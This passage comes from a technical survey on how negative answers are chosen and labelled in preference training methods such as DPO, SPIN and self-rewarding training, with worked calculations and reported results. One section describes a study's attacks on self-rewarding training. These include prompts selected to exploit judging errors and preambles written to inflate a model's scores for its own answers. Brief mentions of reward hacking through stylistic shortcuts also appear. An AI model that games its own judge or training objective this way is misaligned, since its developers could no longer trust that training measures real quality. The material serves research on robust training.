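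More negatives per prompt helped even without the filter. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reduced variance, assuming that the gradients of bad answers vary more than those of good ones. If the bad answers' gradients have three times the standard deviation and are uncorrelated with the good answers' gradients, one positive with nine negatives gives as steady an update as five complete pairs. Adding more negatives to that one positive can never make the update steadier than ten pairs would. Averaging over more negatives also does not correct their labels. If a fifth of the model's answers are good, about a fifth of randomly chosen negatives will be mislabelled, however many are used.

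Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, ran SPIN on real ChatGPT conversations, using replies that had satisfied users as positives and the model's own answers as negatives. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 48.66 to 37.86. Wang and colleagues suspect that the fixed positives had become stale. False negatives are another plausible cause, since a newer model may often write better replies than the ones in the dataset, but the experiment did not measure them. The DRIFT method instead uses replies that users complained about as negatives and the current model's answers as positives. With this method, the model scored 51.06 after two rounds on a similar amount of data.

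### Ranking by a judge or checker

An outside judge can reject only the answers that look worse. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, the developers score the model's samples on writing tasks with a reward model they trained themselves. They construct and label by hand the pairs that teach constraints such as length.

Judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Suppose 60% of pairs have a clear winner and the judge labels 95% of them correctly, while the other 40% are close and the judge labels only 70% of them correctly. Then 15% of all labels are wrong, and four fifths of those errors come from the close pairs. Dropping the close pairs cuts the error rate to 5%. This is a good reason to require a minimum score gap, such as the 2 points required for LLM-jp-4, though doing so also removes the pairs that show the finest distinctions.

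What does a judge with 70% accuracy do to the signal from close pairs? If its errors are random, an answer with a true win rate of $w$ gets a measured win rate of $w'=aw+(1-a)(1-w)$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy. The factor that multiplies each answer's gradient in the first DPO step becomes

$$2w'-1=(2a-1)(2w-1)$$

At $a=0.7$, the expected update has the same direction as with correct labels but is only 40% as large. Developers therefore need about $1/0.4^2\approx6$ times as many pairs to distinguish it equally well from the random variation between pairs.

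Random errors also limit the margin that the model learns. If 30% of labels are wrong across many similar pairs, the average loss is $-0.7\log\sigma(m)-0.3\log\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of the truly better answer. This loss is lowest at $\sigma(m)=0.7$, a margin of about 0.85. At that point, the wrongly labelled pairs have a gradient weight of 0.7 and the correctly labelled ones 0.3, so their gradients cancel on average. With perfect labels, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew. Systematic errors are worse because more data does not average them out. For example, if a judge overrates long answers, the model learns to write long answers.

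Automatic checkers avoid some of these problems in mathematics and programming, but they usually assess only the result. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check treats a trivial formatting mistake the same as a deeply flawed argument. A correct solution that the checker cannot read is wrongly labelled as a negative.

A rejected answer can also be wrong only for its particular prompt. A five-sentence summary fails a request for three sentences but would satisfy a request for five. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) raises the concern that repeated rejection could make a model less likely to write such answers where they are appropriate. For each such failure, the method adds a second pair with a new prompt that describes what the failed answer did satisfy, and marks that answer as the preferred one. The possible effect of the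 original rejection is similar to that of a false negative, although the label was correct.

### The model as its own judge

In self-rewarding training, the model judges its own answers, so its judging mistakes enter the training data. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) attributes many of these mistakes to forced choices between equally good answers. Its remedy is to place less confidence in the preference labels when successive versions of the model rank answers differently. In each round, the model writes five answers per prompt. CREAM ranks them by their implicit reward because prompting a 7-billion-parameter model to grade answers worked poorly. It ranks them once under the current model and once under the previous one, then compares the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of answer pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree.

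If the rankings agree on 8 of the 10 possible pairs, $\tau=0.8-0.2=0.6$. CREAM converts this to a consistency rate $C=(\tau+1)/2=0.8$ and averages it over all prompts. The training loss is

$$L=C\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^+,y^-)+(1-C)\,L_{\text{DPO}}(y^-,y^+)$$

so the best-ranked answer counts as the positive with weight 0.8 and as the negative with weight 0.2. At a margin of zero, the two terms partly cancel and leave 60% of the usual push. A single average applies to the whole dataset, so unclear pairs and obvious ones lose the same proportion of their weight.

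With Llama 2 7B, two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training lowered average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics benchmarks from 49.4% to 40.1%, while CREAM raised it to 50.5%. An outside reward model, aided by the correct answers, raised it to 59.4%, so using a better judge helped far more than being cautious about a poor one. With Llama 3, CREAM reached 83.4%, against 80.7% for ordinary self-rewarding training. But consistent rankings can still be wrong. In the second round with Llama 3, CREAM's consistency rate was 0.92, yet its rankings were right at most 70% of the time. If both versions of the model share a bias, they agree on the wrong answer, and CREAM trains on it as if it were reliable.

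*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures answering and judging separately, treating GPT-5's verdicts as correct. Answer quality is the average score GPT-5 gives the model's answers. Self-reward fidelity is the agreement between the model's verdicts and GPT-5's on the same answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, these are the share of answers GPT-5 approves and the share of verdicts that match. Both measures use answers from the current model, so fidelity can fall because the model judges worse or because it now writes answers that are harder to judge.

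On safety prompts, two Llama models started with nearly equal answer quality, 89.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 88.6% for the 3-billion-parameter one. Their fidelity differed more, at 84.8% and 71.8%. After three rounds of self-rewarding training, the larger model's answer quality rose to 92.2%, while the smaller one's fell to 45.4%. Nobody had tampered with the smaller model's training, so poor judging is a likely explanation, although the models also differ in size.

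Zhu and colleagues then attacked the training by changing only the prompts. One attack selected prompts on which the model's verdicts disagreed most with GPT-5's. The other added short preambles written to raise the model's scores for its own answers without raising GPT-5's scores. The larger Llama model's answer quality ended at 74.5% under the first attack and 71.3% under the second. CREAM kept answer quality higher than ordinary self-rewarding training did in all eight combinations of model and attack, but large drops remained. Even with CREAM, Qwen2.5-7B ended at 58.7% under the preamble attack.

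In the most informative experiment, the researchers damaged the labels directly by flipping a chosen share of the larger Llama model's correct verdicts, in the first round only. They trained two copies of the model on the same damaged data. After that round, one copy judged its own answers as usual, while a frozen copy of the original model judged the other copy's answers. The table gives the changes in answer quality in percentage points.

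| Fidelity after flipping | Change in round 1 (both) | Rounds 2–3, updated judge | Rounds 2–3, frozen judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% fidelity, the bad labels themselves lowered the score by only half a point. Almost all the damage came later, as the model trained on its own increasingly poor judgments. Zhu and colleagues describe a transition region, roughly 72–81% fidelity for this model, in which training goes from improving the model to making it worse. The region was different for the smaller Llama model, so the safe level depends on the model.

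A calculation suggests why the first round did so little harm. Suppose 90% of answers are safe and the judge labels 85% of both safe and unsafe answers correctly. Of 100 answers, it rejects 8.5 unsafe ones and 13.5 safe ones, so 61% of the negatives are actually safe. This happens even with a fairly accurate judge because nearly all the answers are safe. But about 98% of the answers it accepts are safe too. If accepted and rejected answers are paired at random, most pairs contain two safe answers, which makes them wasteful, but only about 1% rank an unsafe answer above a safe one.

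The proposed remedy, Projection Decoupling Defense, limits how much answer training changes the model's judging. At the start of each round, it takes 16 fixed question–answer pairs and calculates which changes to the parameters would shift the model's verdicts on them. It then removes half of the part of every update $\Delta$ that lies along those directions:

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta-\tfrac12\,QQ^\top\Delta$$

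The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions. For the larger Llama model, projection raised final answer quality under the prompt-selection attack from 74.5% to 85.2%, but lowered it by 0.3 points when there was no attack. Freezing the judge did better under the attack, at 87.7%, and slightly worse without one. On Qwen2.5-7B, projection beat the frozen judge under attack, 81.7% to 79.4%. Each result comes from a single run, and the method does not distinguish harmful changes in judging from useful ones. In training without an attack, about 45% of what it removed would have improved the model's judging.

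Monitoring fidelity also requires few labelled answers. For the larger Llama model, estimates from 32 oracle-labelled answers averaged 90.5% after normal training and 73.3% after the prompt-selection attack, close to the full measurements of 91.1% and 74.4%.

### Asking a model for a bad answer

Developers can avoid judging answers by prompting a model to produce a negative one. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a base model two nearly identical prompts, one describing its reply as harmless and the other as harmful. They labelled the reply to the first prompt positive and the reply to the second negative. They then trained a preference model on these pairs and used it to guide reinforcement learning.

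When LLaMA-7B wrote the replies, the resulting preference model agreed with human harmlessness labels 52.4% of the time. When LLaMA-7B instead compared two replies to one ordinary prompt, agreement was 35.6%, worse than chance. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that kept the contrasting replies but had the model relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the version with the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. When LLaMA-30B wrote and judged the replies, that figure fell to 55%, and GPT-4 preferred the relabelled version on story outlines. Requested negatives therefore helped most when the model was a poor judge.

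A method that labels replies by their prompt produces false negatives when a model asked for a bad reply gives a good one. Yang and colleagues used base models with no safety training, but an aligned model asked for a harmful reply may refuse, and the method would then reject a proper refusal.

More recent methods add specific faults to good answers. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) told aligned models to insert factual errors, faulty logic or invented details. They then trained models with KTO, a relative of DPO that does not need paired answers. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 42.4% to 60.2%, compared with 51.0% after the same training on an existing preference dataset. Llama 3 8B also became more truthful, but its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 68.5% to 62.9%. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), GPT-4.1 rewrote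 parts of good solutions so that they skipped steps or relied on a tool's output instead of reasoning. The researchers kept only rewrites with the same correct result, so checking final answers would not have revealed the fault. They then used DPO to train GPT-4.1 against these rewrites.

### Requested mistakes and real ones

When a model is prompted to write a bad answer, it might produce one that it would almost never give to a user's ordinary question. It therefore matters whether these requested answers resemble the model's real mistakes, but the evidence is thin and mostly indirect.

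Some evidence suggests that imitated errors are caricatures of real ones. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) compared bugs that language models wrote in imitation of students with bugs from real students. Human annotators took 83.7% of the imitations for student work and rated them more plausible than the real bugs. But the imitations were mostly clean, textbook errors with a single cause, while 28.3% of the real submissions fitted none of the study's main categories. This shows that convincing errors can still cover too narrow a range, though it is only an analogy here, because a model imitating students is not reproducing its own mistakes.

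*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an error generator based on a study of a model's multiplication mistakes. The generator reproduced nearly all the errors in 100 of the model's faulty solutions, token for token, but training on its errors still did not teach models to correct themselves. Arithmetic mistakes are also far easier to catalogue than bad advice or misleading explanations.

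Results in *RLCSD* (2026) suggest that one arbitrary bad answer can be a poor stand-in for the mistake a model made. The paper's method scores a model's solution by comparing how well it fits a correct example and an incorrect one. For wrong solutions, the signal from a single incorrect example pointed the wrong way 51% of the time, because the example often contained a different kind of error from the solution. Averaging over several incorrect examples reduced this to under 8%. The method does not train on DPO pairs, so this is only indirect evidence about DPO.

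Artificial negatives can work better than ordinary samples. Di and colleagues trained a separate model to write wrong solutions that look right, rewarding it for a wrong final answer and convincing reasoning. In one example, a reward model gave such a solution a score of 3.34, the correct solution 3.21 and an ordinary wrong sample −3.13. DPO with these solutions as negatives improved three models that had already had reinforcement learning, while ordinary wrong samples did not improve all three. The results support using plausible negatives, but they do not show that these negatives match the mistakes the models make unprompted.

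Making negatives worse or more realistic may also help little by itself, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that widening the quality gap within a pair helps largely because it improves the accepted answer.

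## When the negatives are too easy

A correctly labelled pair can still teach a model almost nothing if its two answers are too easy to tell apart. DPO gives a pair less weight as the model learns to separate the answers, so an easy pair soon adds little to training. Until then, the model learns whatever feature separates the answers most quickly, which may have little to do with quality.

### How a pair loses its weight

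The DPO loss for a single pair with margin $m$ is $-\log\sigma(m)=\log(1+e^{-m})$. Its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\log(1+e^{-m})=-\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}=-\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}=-\sigma(-m)$$

This gives each pair's update the weight $\sigma(-m)$. The table shows how quickly that weight falls as $m$ grows. The last column assumes the pairs' gradients are otherwise equally large.

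| Margin | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Pairs needed to match one new pair |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 75 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 11,000 |

Some optimisers partly hide this effect. RMSProp, for example, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a model can keep changing even when the weights on all the pairs are small. But an easy pair still contributes far less to the update than a harder pair in the same batch.

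A margin of 10 can be easy to reach because log-probabilities add up over tokens. At $\beta=0.1$, the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities has to change by 100. If both answers have 300 tokens and the change is spread evenly, each token of the positive becomes about 18% more probable and each token of the negative about 15% less. A formal tone or a habit of using lists affects many tokens, so a slight shift in style can produce a large margin. If the answers differ only in one wrong digit, that digit has to account for nearly the whole change.

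At the start of training, a string of random words gets a weight of one half, just like a subtle factual error. But the model hardly ever writes random words, so making them less likely frees almost no probability for better answers.

### The precedent in noise-contrastive estimation

In NCE, crude noise can be too easy from the first step. The weight on a noise sample is $\sigma(\log p_\theta-\log p_n)$, which is close to zero if the model already assigns the sample a much lower probability than the noise distribution does. Goodfellow noted that models trained against overly simple noise often underfit badly. A model can distinguish photographs from random static by learning that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. After that it classifies almost every image correctly, so little gradient remains for learning what a face looks like. To prevent this, Gutmann and Hyvärinen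 advise using noise that resembles the data.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call the extreme case a density chasm. A classifier can separate two distributions almost perfectly and still poorly estimate the ratio between their probabilities, which NCE needs to learn. They found that this typically happens when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions exceeds about 20 nats. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over samples from the first distribution, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

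One test used a classifier to estimate the density ratio between a very narrow Gaussian distribution and a broad one. The classifier had a single adjustable parameter and could represent the correct ratio exactly, but its estimate from 10,000 samples was far off. Each reduction of the error by a fixed amount required multiplying the number of samples. The proposed remedy was to build a chain of intermediate datasets between the two distributions, estimate the ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiply the results.

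Language model answers can easily be this far apart. If human answers differ from a model's by an average of only 0.1 nats per token, the divergence over 300 tokens is 30 nats. Pairs made from a model's own answers are much closer. Suppose a consistent judge picks the best and worst of four samples, and let $u$ again be the share of the model's answers that an answer beats. Relative to the model's own distribution, the best answer has density $4u^3$ and the worst $4(1-u)^3$, so the divergence between them is

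$$\int_0^1 4u^3\,\log\frac{u^3}{(1-u)^3}\,du=5.5\ \text{nats}$$

whatever the length of the answers. Such pairs can still be easy, though. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, length alone separates every pair.

Poor noise also causes problems that more data would not solve. Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, proved that badly chosen noise can make the loss surface so flat that gradient descent makes little progress. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE*, showed that even Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the data can make optimisation exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. However, *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) concludes that the ideal noise may be hard to sample and only modestly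 more efficient than noise that matches the data.

### Selecting harder negatives

Chen, Liu and colleagues tested whether harder negatives help DPO. For each prompt, their one-step chain picks the negative from several candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\hat r_\theta}$. For example, five candidates with implicit rewards of 1, 0.5, 0, −1 and −3 have probabilities of 47%, 29%, 17%, 6% and 1%. If the positive has an implicit reward of 2, selecting negatives this way raises the average gradient weight from 0.12 with random selection to 0.20. All implicit rewards are zero when training begins, so selection is random at first and favors harder negatives only as the model changes.

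Chen, Liu and colleagues trained two SFT models on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt from different language models. They used the top-ranked answer as the positive, discarded the second to reduce label noise because it might be as good as the first, and kept the other five as candidate negatives. In a further test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote six answers per prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter version chose the best one. The table gives win rates in per cent against GPT-4 on two chat benchmarks, judged by another language model and averaged over three runs. The last column shows results for a version that used the latest checkpoint to generate new answers for each third of the training.

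| Model and benchmark | DPO, random negative | Best of nine other methods | Reward-based selection | Same, with new answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 30.9 | 30.5 |
| Mistral 7B SFT, Arena-Hard | 42.0 | 49.7 | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT, AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 35.8 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT, Arena-Hard | 60.3 | 60.7 | 63.8 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 72.6 |
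| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arena-Hard | 75.9 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 77.7 |

Reward-based selection beat DPO in all six comparisons. The largest gains, on Mistral, are the least certain, because the DPO runs had standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points. The selected negatives reduced these to 0.9 and 2.0. More consistent training may therefore matter as much as the higher average.

The researchers say that selection helped less when one model wrote all the candidates, because those answers were less diverse. The results only partly support this. The Instruct model gained just 0.8 points over DPO on Arena-Hard, where another method, CPO, did better. But its 2.7-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 was larger than the SFT version's 2.1. On AlpacaEval 2, generating new answers helped the Instruct model more than selecting hard ones, as online DPO with random negatives matched the selection method's 72.6%. On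 Arena-Hard, however, selection raised the score from 73.3% to 77.7%.

To isolate the effect of difficulty, Chen, Liu and colleagues also tried always choosing the candidate with the highest implicit reward (the hardest negative) or the lowest (the easiest). The easiest negatives gave worse and more variable results. Sampling according to reward worked best overall, although always taking the hardest did about as well when all five candidates were available. Performance fell as the researchers removed the better-ranked candidates. This suggests that negatives should be fairly good answers, but removing candidates also left fewer to choose from.

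Using more negatives did not have the same effect. With three random negatives per prompt instead of one, the Llama SFT model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 33.7% to 34.4%. With reward-based selection, the same change raised it from 35.8% to 37.4%. Pairing each positive with all of its negatives gave a score of 34.2% and made DPO take four times as long. The selection step added only about 30% to training time.

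Close resemblance to the positive is not enough to make a negative hard. In another test, the researchers copied each positive, swapped two of its tokens and added the result to the candidates. DPO that always used this damaged copy as the negative produced a model that scored only 1.08% on AlpacaEval 2. Random selection from the enlarged set gave 23.62%, and reward-based selection gave 28.98%. The last score is still almost 7 points lower than without the damaged copies, so reward-based selection reduced the harm from near-identical pairs but did not eliminate it.

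### Old negatives and new ones

A negative that was hard at first becomes easy as the model learns. In *SPACE*, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of keeping the same negatives by training Mistral 7B for extra epochs, or passes through the data, on its first round of generated answers. Scores rose at first, then levelled off below those of a model that generated new answers after the first round and trained on them for two epochs. The researchers attribute the plateau to the unchanged negatives.

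However, a new round also resets every margin to zero, which restores the weights that had shrunk. Part of the gain may come from this reset. The experiment used *SPACE*'s own loss, so the effect could be larger or smaller with SPIN or DPO.

Generating more answers from the same checkpoint was less efficient than running another round. One round with seven generated answers per human answer took 18.4 hours and reached an average score of 51.06% across ten benchmarks. Two rounds with one generated answer each reached a slightly higher score, 51.48%, in 8.1 hours, less than half the time. Repeated rounds also loosely resemble the chain of Rhodes and colleagues, because each checkpoint should write answers somewhat closer to the human ones.

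### Shortcuts for telling the authors apart

When one author writes all the positives and another writes all the negatives, as in SPIN's data, anything that identifies the author also predicts the label. The model can then widen the margin by learning differences in length, layout or tone, even when these are unrelated to quality.

In the DRIFT paper, Wang and colleagues say researchers have shown that pairing fixed reference answers with self-generated negatives risks model collapse and reward hacking, which means doing well on the training objective without learning what it was supposed to teach. They cite *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the DRIFT paper. In that study, the researchers ran DPO on six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 10,000 safety-related prompts and several sources of answers. They then gave the models 100 harmful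 requests and had GPT-4o score the responses for harmfulness. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the percentage of responses that received the highest score.

| Model | Dataset's own pairs | Dataset positive, self-generated negative | GPT-4o positive, self-generated negative | Model's own best and worst |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B | 22 | 51 | 53 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 64 | 56 | 16 |
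| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4 | 31 | 30 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 25 | 56 | 52 | 3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 35 | 69 | 66 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41 | 68 | 66 | 29 |

The first two columns use the same source of positives, which people selected from model-written answers. Replacing only the dataset's negatives with self-generated ones made all six models much less safe. Pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model, gave the best results throughout.

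The training curves are consistent with a shortcut. With GPT-4o's answers as the positives, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, whereas it declined slowly when both answers came from the model. A linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the self-generated ones almost perfectly. Across the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that were too hard to separate may have contained little information about safety.

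*More is Less* did not identify the shortcut, and the most obvious candidates, length, formatting and relevance, do not explain the result. Matching the average lengths of the positives and negatives changed one attack success rate from 51% to 49%. Removing leftover template markers, speaker labels and list symbols raised it to 60%, and keeping only pairs that were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 test requests, the smaller changes are well within random variation.

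False negatives are another possible explanation. The models had already been through SFT on 50,000 safety examples, so some of their own answers were probably good refusals. Without a judge, those refusals would have been used as rejected answers along with the unsafe ones. When a reward model chose the best and worst answers from a pool of eleven models, attack success rates were between 4% and 39%, far below those for most of the unjudged pairs. But in that pool, who wrote an answer is also a less reliable clue to whether it was chosen or rejected, so both explanations remain possible.

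The claim about reward hacking therefore has some support, but *More is Less* does not show model collapse. It used one dataset per training run instead of repeated rounds, and scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The DRIFT paper's experiments are better evidence of a decline. With fixed positives from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many language models, two rounds of SPIN lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's WildBench score from 48.7 to 25.9. With repeated DPO on the model's own ranked answers, the score stayed at 48.5. Here too, false negatives could cause such a decline without any stylistic shortcut.

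### What clearly worse negatives can teach

Easy negatives can still be useful. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model, on pairs of answers from two smaller models. For every prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the positive and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the negative, with no judge involved. This raised the model's average score on eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much larger models to write answers and GPT-4o to judge them, raised it to 63.0.

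Training could help even when the preferred answers came from a model much weaker than the one being trained. Qwen 2.5 1.5B averaged 45.8, but training Tülu to prefer its answers to those of the 0.5B model raised Tülu's score to 59.3. The direction of the preference mattered in a separate experiment, where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved from 63.9 to 64.3 when trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model, and fell to 63.2 when the researchers reversed the labels.

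Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets from every possible pairing of seven Qwen models. Larger quality gaps gave better results up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Beyond that, the gains levelled off but did not disappear. Based on the weight calculation, one possible reason is that the model separates pairs with very large gaps sooner. Two datasets with small gaps made the model worse. Their positives came from the 72B model and their negatives from the 32B or 14B model, so training pushed down answers that were much better than Tülu's own.

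The researchers also proved that a contrast between two poor teachers can help a better student in a simple classification task. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosine similarities between the correct parameters and those of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. With enough dimensions and a suitable training length, the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s$$

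where $s$ measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. In high dimensions, $s$ is usually close to zero. With teachers at 0.5 and 0.3 and a student at 0.8, the left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. For a student at 0.95, it falls to about 0.02, so the same teachers have less to offer. The proof uses a loss without DPO's shrinking weight, so it explains why an easy contrast can point in the right direction but not how long the model keeps learning from it.

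These results need not contradict the evidence for harder negatives. Delta learning shows that a clearly worse answer can teach a lot before the model separates the pairs, particularly across many different prompts. Chen, Liu and colleagues show that harder negatives can teach somewhat more than easier ones. The 3B and 1.5B Qwen models also belong to the same family and probably share much of their style, so competence may account for more of the difference between them than between GPT-4o and a 7B model.

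*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that the quality of the positives matters most. This is harder to reconcile with the finding by Geng and colleagues that better positives helped until they roughly matched the model in training, but added little beyond that. Both findings could hold if the positives in a dataset start below that level, because improving them also widens the gap to the negatives. Where the positives are already good enough, the size and nature of the gap may matter more.

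A smaller experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how a useful contrast and a shortcut can work the same way. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Both answers in each pair had fewer headings than the model normally wrote, but the model learned from the difference between them to add more, and nothing in the data set a limit.

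## When the negatives are as good as the accepted answers

As a model improves, the negatives it writes improve too. In SPIN, the human answers stay the same from round to round, so the two answers in a pair grow more alike as training succeeds. In self-rewarding training, the model writes both answers, and a strong model's worst answer may be nearly as good as its best. Several researchers argue that the training signal then vanishes and the model stagnates or gets worse. The difference between the answers probably does shrink in both methods, but it is less clear that this does harm, because a model that has learned all it can from its data should also stop changing.

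### SPIN's shrinking gains

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds of SPIN on Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about one point together. Chen and colleagues took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model had reached a limit.

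Their Theorem 5.2 describes where that limit should lie. It assumes that the loss function $\ell$ is convex and decreasing, with a negative slope at zero, and that some setting of the parameters reproduces the distribution of human answers exactly. The theorem has two parts:

- If the checkpoint already matches the human distribution, it is a global minimum of the SPIN loss for every $\lambda$.
- If it does not match, there is some $\lambda$ for which the checkpoint is not a minimum, so training can still change it.

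The second part fits the earlier result that a SPIN round begins as ordinary SFT, so the model changes as long as the SFT gradient is not zero.

The theorem concerns the average loss over unlimited data and does not predict how close a real model will get. Benchmark scores cannot settle this either, because a plateau could mean that the model now writes like the UltraChat data, or that UltraChat contains little more that would help with grade-school mathematics and the other five tests.

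### Does the loss become a constant?

*SPACE* gives a more worrying account of the plateau. In its experiments, SPIN's scores peaked in the third round and then fell. It argues that this happens because once the generated answer equals the human one, the SPIN loss no longer depends on the parameters, so every possible model minimises it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, make the same argument for their own method, T-SPIN.

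The claim is correct for identical texts. The margin is a text's implicit reward minus itself, so it is always zero and the loss stays at $\log 2$. This can happen with short answers. In one example from *SPACE*, the question is which song Liam Payne dedicated to his grandfather, and by the third round the model's answer matched the dataset's word for word. Long answers almost never match exactly. If a model gives an answer a log-probability of −200, the chance of sampling that exact text is about 1 in $10^{87}$.

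When the accepted and rejected answers are identical, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. Such a pair wastes some computation but contributes nothing to the model's update, so it does not explain why scores would fall.

A more realistic case is that the model and the humans write different texts but draw them from the same distribution. Swapping the two answers in a pair then gives an equally likely pair, whose margin $m$ has the opposite sign. The average loss is therefore

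$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(m)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(m)+\ell(-m)\big]\;\ge\;\ell(0)$$

where the inequality holds because $\ell$ is convex. The current model has a margin of zero on every pair, so it reaches the lower bound. This proves the first part of Theorem 5.2. For SPIN's logistic loss,

$$\tfrac12\big(\ell(m)+\ell(-m)\big)=\log 2+\log\cosh\frac m2\approx\log 2+\frac{m^2}{8}$$

so any change that creates margins, in either direction, raises the average loss. Far from being constant, the loss has a single best distribution, which is the one the model already has.

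The claim would hold for a linear loss, because the average margin is then zero for every model. It would also hold for the formula that *SPACE* gives for SPIN, which applies $\ell$ to each answer's reward separately and subtracts the results. But SPIN applies $\ell$ to the difference between the rewards, and the argument above depends on that.

In the matched case, only sampling noise remains, but a small $\lambda$ makes its effect worse. Suppose humans and the checkpoint both choose between answers A and B with equal probability, and the model shifts to choosing A 80% of the time. At $\lambda=1$, the average loss rises from 0.693 to 0.805. At $\lambda=0.1$, it rises only to 0.694, so the loss does almost nothing to prevent the shift.

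Suppose training uses 1,000 such pairs. About 500 contain one A and one B, and by chance A might be the human answer in 261 of them. Training until the loss stopped falling would move the model to 52% A at $\lambda=1$, but to 71% at $\lambda=0.1$. The data contain no real preference for A, and chance often produces a deviation this large. The example exaggerates the effect, because actual runs stop after two passes through the data and a language model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts. But it supports the advice of Chen and colleagues to increase $\lambda$ as the model approaches the data.

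Noise could therefore make a nearly finished model wander, especially with RMSProp, the optimiser in both papers, which scales up small gradients.

SPIN may never have reached this point, however. Wang and colleagues tracked log-probabilities during T-SPIN's comparison runs and found that in SPIN's second and third rounds, the model gave the human answers lower probability than its own. Training with SPIN shifts this difference in favour of the human answers, so the gap must have existed when each round began. If the distributions had matched, the average log-probabilities of the two sets of answers would have been equal at the start.

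### Scoring each answer separately

With one generated answer per human answer, as in the main experiments, the loss in *SPACE* is

$$L_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\rho(y))+\log\sigma(-\rho(y'))\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}$$

This is the NCE objective with the last checkpoint as the noise distribution. If the two texts are identical, the loss is lowest at $\rho=0$, so training on the pair keeps the answer's probability at its previous value instead of having no effect.

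*SPACE* proves that a model that has reached the human distribution will stay there. By the symmetry argument, the same is true of SPIN, at least on average, so this theorem cannot explain a difference between their results. The difference might instead come from the reward $\rho$, which has no $\lambda$ in front of it. Near the matched distribution, the *SPACE* loss curves about as sharply as SPIN's does at $\lambda=1$. In the example with 1,000 pairs, *SPACE* would also move the model to about 52% A. Running SPIN at $\lambda=1$ would help show how much of the benefit comes from separating the terms.

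The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks, in per cent. Both methods used 50,000 prompts from UltraChat.

| Round | SPIN, Mistral 7B | SPACE, Mistral 7B | SPIN, Zephyr 7B | SPACE, Zephyr 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 48.42 | 48.42 | 44.88 | 44.88 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 50.18 | 46.69 | 47.42 |
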